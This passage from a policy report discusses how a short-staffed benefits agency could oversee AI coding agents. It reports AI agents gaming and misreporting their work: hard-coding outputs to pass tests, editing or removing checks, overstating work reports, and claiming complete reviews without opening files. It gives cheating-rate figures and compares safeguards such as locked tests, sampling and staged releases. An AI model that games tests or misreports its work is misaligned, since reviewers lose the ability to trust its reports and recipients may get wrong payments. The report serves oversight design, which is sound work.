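A reviewer without time to read the code may rely on the agent's statement that all the tests passed. That statement can be true even when the code is wrong. Suppose the test for the rounding fix uses the three amounts from the recipient's complaint and checks that the result is $346.00. The agent could write code that returns $346.00 whenever the inputs are exactly those amounts. The test would pass, but every other recipient would get the same payment as before.

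In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published data on how often models do this, which researchers call reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the other extreme, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

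If the benefits agency's agent had 200 chances a week to cheat, at these rates it would cheat about twice a week with the best model, eight times with the Claude models and 126 times with the worst. An ordinary ticket may not offer a chance to cheat, so the real numbers could be much lower. But TechRadar quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work.

The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, even the lowest cheating rate, Opus 5.5's, was 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. An agency can use these figures to compare models, but not to predict how often its own agent will cheat.

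Agents also misreport their work even when they haven't cheated on a test. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every instruction it should have run.

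AI reviewers can also fail to read everything they are asked to review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Newer models may do better, but before an agency counts an AI reviewer's approval as a review, it should check the log to see which files the reviewer opened.

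### The October 2026 dispute

At an industry conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, two federal officials disagreed about keeping humans in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" because cutbacks had left too few staff and too little contract support. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop", according to MeriTalk (2026).

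Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and would let them work without a person only where an agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and monitored them continuously. Phogat compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because the person who hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. Neither official was talking specifically about code.

The evidence supports Rojas if "in the loop" means approving each step. Agencies would use scarce staff time on approvals that catch few problems, and the capacity calculation shows how quickly agents can produce more changes than a small team can review, even when it reviews only finished changes. Phogat's argument is about responsibility, and losing staff does not make an agency less responsible. The reported remarks do not specify which actions CBP requires a person to approve or how the agency finds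 time for those approvals.

Rojas's alternative also needs skilled people to set the agents' permissions, investigate alerts and recognize when a report is wrong. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity work at the Government Accountability Office, told the same conference that the government does not have enough oversight or ability to understand the technology. If USDA has lost the people who could review an agent's code, it may also have lost those who could interpret the monitoring.

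The workforce shrank across the government. OPM director Scott Kupor wrote in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and about 68,000 had joined, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*. That is a net loss of about 249,000. The figures do not show how many of those people worked in IT, at USDA or on code review.

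### Matching approval to the consequences

If people cannot review everything closely, an agency can save their attention for the changes that matter most. Consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes one way to do this, an "authority ladder", in the FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. On the lowest rung, AI only gives advice and a person acts on it. On the middle rung, an agent can take reversible actions in a confined environment, with short-lived credentials and full logging. On the top rung, it can run code on live systems or alter important records, but only after the agency gets an independent evaluation and tests its incident response plans.

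Each agent would have an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the data and networks it can reach, and what it can do without human approval. The benefits agency could put the statement in its security plan, where the authorizing official would see it. If someone later gave Ortiz's agent access to the release pipeline, the agent would move up a rung and an official would have to approve the added authority.

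The ladder sorts agents by their access, not by what their code does. An agent confined to a development system could still write the income rule that ends 900 households' benefits. Kang's three-tier scheme instead sorts each task by its consequences and by what the code connects to. A change to a small shared function goes to the strictest tier if a regulated function depends directly on it. A task that the software can't classify confidently usually moves there too, unless it already meets the test for the middle tier.

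There is little evidence for either proposal. Tsipursky offers no data, and Kang's estimate of the time saved comes from a model. The best indirect support is that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people engage more when they get fewer, more meaningful questions. But they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

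The main objection is that whoever or whatever sorts the tasks can get it wrong. Kang concedes that a task can end up in too low a tier if the software is confident in wrong information. For example, a ticket called "tidy up rounding helper" sounds harmless but could change payment amounts. The agency could reduce this risk by having a person review every change to the payment calculation's files, whatever the ticket says. That would still miss a change elsewhere that altered the amounts before they reached those files.

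### Independent tests

Tests that don't come from the coding agent, such as the benefits specialist's dozen payments, can run on every change at any hour. The pipeline should store these tests where the agent cannot edit them, run them itself and record the results.

Evidence from NIST supports keeping the tests out of the agent's reach. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the records of older models working on 498 software repairs. Several models had edited the tests, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading, so the edits did not help. OpenAI's o4-mini still passed five tasks by cheating. It removed existing checks from the program or added code to satisfy the tests.

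Hidden tests are meant to catch that second kind of cheating, since an agent can't tailor its code to cases it hasn't seen, but they may add less than expected. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting it and found that hidden tests gave only a minimal improvement over an AI model that judged the solutions, which was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

The agency could also run the old and new payment programs on last month's records and compare the results, as CBP could with its cargo code. The rounding fix changes no payment by more than a cent, so a $20 increase for Ortiz's relative would stand out. A person would have to look only at the unexpected differences.

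However, tests cover only what someone thought to test. Every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed the available checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found a similar limit on AI reviewers in small experiments with five planted bugs each. Claude caught all the textbook errors in every run, but detection of bugs that required subject knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. A second AI reviewer would therefore be a poor substitute for the benefits specialist.

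### Sampling

The reviewers could also read fewer changes and spend more time on each. In the capacity example, they have time for 9,000 of 40,000 lines, or about 22%. They might spend half of that time on the payment calculation and the rest thoroughly reading a random 10% of the other changes.

Random selection helps deter misconduct because developers cannot know which changes a reviewer will read. If a dishonest developer slipped in one bad change a month, a 10% sample would have about a 72% chance of including at least one within a year. If reviewers recognized only 39% of the bad changes they read, as in the experiment with silent defects, the chance of catching the developer would fall to about 38%. That might still deter a developer who could lose their career.

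Sampling also gives the agency an estimate of how many defects get through, but only if it knows how many its reviewers miss. Suppose they read 60 changes and find three with defects, or 5%. If they catch only 39% of defects, the true rate is closer to 13%. The agency could measure how many defects reviewers miss by planting harmless errors in test copies. It could then tell the reviewers which ones they missed. The improvement in the second round of the same experiment suggests that this feedback might help, though nobody seems to have tested it on federal reviewers.

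With sampling, 90% of the ordinary changes would go live without a person reading them. Sampling can reveal that an agent writes bad code, but it is poor protection against a single disastrous change. The agency would also still have to analyze each change's impact and get two approvals where it has required them.

### Reversible releases

With a reversible release, the agency keeps the old version ready and installs the new one for a small group first, perhaps 1% of recipients, or 4,000 people. If error rates or payment totals move outside set limits, software restores the old version, so most recipients would never see a bad change. This suits a small team because it spends time only on releases that go wrong.

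Engineers have used gradual releases for years, but there is little research on whether they can make up for weaker review of AI-written code. The stable rate of reversals at the company that He and colleagues studied does not show whether they can, because a team reverses a change only when it notices a problem. A one-cent error would not set off an alarm unless the agency had programmed one for it.

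Restoring the old program also does not undo what the new one did. If a change exposes payment records, the people who copied them still have the information. If the new income rule wrongly cuts off nine households during a trial release, the agency can restore the code in minutes and pay them what it owes, but one of them may already have missed a rent payment.
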